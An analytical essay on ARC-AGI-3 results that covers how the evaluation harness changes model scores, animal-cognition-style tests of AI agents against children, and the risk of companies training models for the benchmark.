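OpenAI had complained about the harness in July. Its models reason privately before each reply, and the official harness deleted that reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest moves too. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

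In that test, a company evaluated its own product on public games. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a much larger effect on the hidden games. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
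|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning turned off in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so small differences within a column, such as Astra doing worse with a little reasoning than with none, may be luck. The gap between the columns is far too large and consistent to dismiss as luck.

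Sometimes the harness can fairly be said to have solved the game. Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses after studying three of the public games. With one of these, from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on yet another it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had apparently built in a strategy that suited some games and not others, so part of the understanding behind the high score was theirs.

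The Provider Adapter is different because, according to ARC Prize, it adds memory but no advice about the games. Nobody tells Astra anything about the goal, and it has to remember what it has found out for itself. If we wiped a crow's memory after every stone it dropped, its failure would not show that it did not understand water. The 99.9% score therefore seems the better evidence of whether Astra can come to understand an unfamiliar game.

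The standard harness is the better guide to whether Astra outperforms its rivals, because every model plays under the same conditions. TNW admits that its coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. Other models might also score much higher with a harness that kept their reasoning.

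Chollet had argued for a minimal harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports his view that if ordinary people can solve a new task without special help, a general intelligence should not need it either. This is a good argument against the Duke harness, but a less convincing one against letting a model remember its own reasoning, since the human testers remembered theirs. ARC Prize still holds that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, but it now publishes both kinds of score.

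### What Astra seems to have learned

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that models mostly either fail to work out a game or, once they have, play about as efficiently as people. It had expected that even a model that could solve the games would need to explore far more than a person.

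Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which changes to make in what order. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for coloured mechanisms. This looks like an internal model written down but, as with Othello-GPT, a readable record might not guide the moves. In the standard harness, an experimenter could test this by editing a note, for example by swapping two controls, and checking whether Astra then presses the wrong one. It would be even better evidence if Astra noticed the mistake after one press and corrected the note.

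In another set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together. The people whose scores set the baseline had no such tools and no scratch pad.

ARC Prize and OpenAI drew different conclusions from this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. At the launch, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that brought AGI. ARC Prize agreed that Astra had matched and surpassed people in action efficiency, and called this a step change. It did not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite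 goals, unlike most of the world.

ARC Prize is right to stop there. Near-perfect scores on these games are strong evidence that Astra can discover the rules of small, orderly worlds. Learning to run a farm takes more, because the goals conflict and an experiment may take a year.

### Animal experiments in a virtual arena

In 2019 Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret and the philosopher Marta Halina launched the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition for AI programs in a simulated three-dimensional arena. Each program controlled a simple body that looked for food among walls, ramps and movable blocks. Competitors could train their programs in the arena, but they did not know the tests in advance. Many of the tests copied animal experiments, such as those in which an animal must reach food by a detour, remember food that has gone out of sight, or work out by elimination where the food is.

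In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and his colleagues compared 30 of these programs with 52 children aged six to ten, who did the same tasks in a video game. The two groups were about equally good at basic navigation, but the children did clearly better on detours, hidden food and elimination. Both groups did badly when they had to use tools.

The equal scores on navigation make this comparison useful. A program that walks into walls will fail to find hidden food, whatever it knows about hidden things. These programs could steer about as well as the children, so poor steering is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The tool tasks are less informative. Children of that age use tools every day, so they may have struggled with the simulation more than with the idea of using a tool.

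In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and his colleagues put language models into the same arena. The models received pictures of what the body could see and steered it with written commands. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro could complete some of the tasks without special training, but the children again did better. All three models predate the rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3, so their results are a poor guide to how current models would do. It would be interesting to know how Astra would do, because the arena requires continuous judgements of distance and direction from pictures, and the ConceptARC results show that a model can be good at rules but very bad at images.

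### Training for the test

When a benchmark matters, companies optimise their models for it, and it may come to measure familiarity with the benchmark instead of the ability it was meant to test. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, compare this to teaching to the test in schools.

ARC Prize believes that this happened to its earlier puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are the colours ARC uses for 3 and 6, but nobody had told the model so or mentioned ARC. It had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC material. This does not show that it had seen the hidden puzzles, but a model can do well on those without having seen them. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning.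 After millions of these puzzles, few of the hidden ones will be very new to the model.

The foundation's main defence is to keep changing the test. It designed the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 to be unlike the public ones, and it plans to release a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year. It also ignores scores on the public games when ranking models. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying people's moves, which is LOOK-UP in another form. One entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* got the same score with a custom harness that builds and tests a model of each game, which may be a much more impressive achievement.

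The hidden games could still leak, because ARC Prize has to send them through a company's servers to test its model. ARC Prize requires the company to agree to keep no data, and it watches for a narrowing gap between public and hidden scores. That gap is hard to interpret because the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as materially easier than the hidden ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the hidden games used for these scores.

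Because the score measures efficiency, a program that tries every button in every order may eventually win but will score almost nothing. The score cannot distinguish a model that is good at working out new games from one that has trained on thousands of similar games and knows what to try first, since both need few actions. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months could come partly from skill at new games and partly from such training. Companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot say how much each contributed.

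People also come to these puzzles prepared. Most of ARC Prize's testers had probably played video games, and all of them had spent decades among objects that fall, collide and block the way. We don't usually count a person's experience with other games against her understanding of a new one. Practice on similar games is a problem when we use the score to predict performance elsewhere.

Designers could test how far the skill extends by breaking the assumptions that the games share. For example, solid objects could pass through each other on every third turn, or the player could control everything except the piece that looks like the player. Both people and models would have to unlearn those assumptions. If Astra lost far more of its efficiency than people who had never seen ARC-AGI-3 did, its success would seem to depend on familiar kinds of game. A similar loss would make it hard to argue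 that Astra had only trained for the test.
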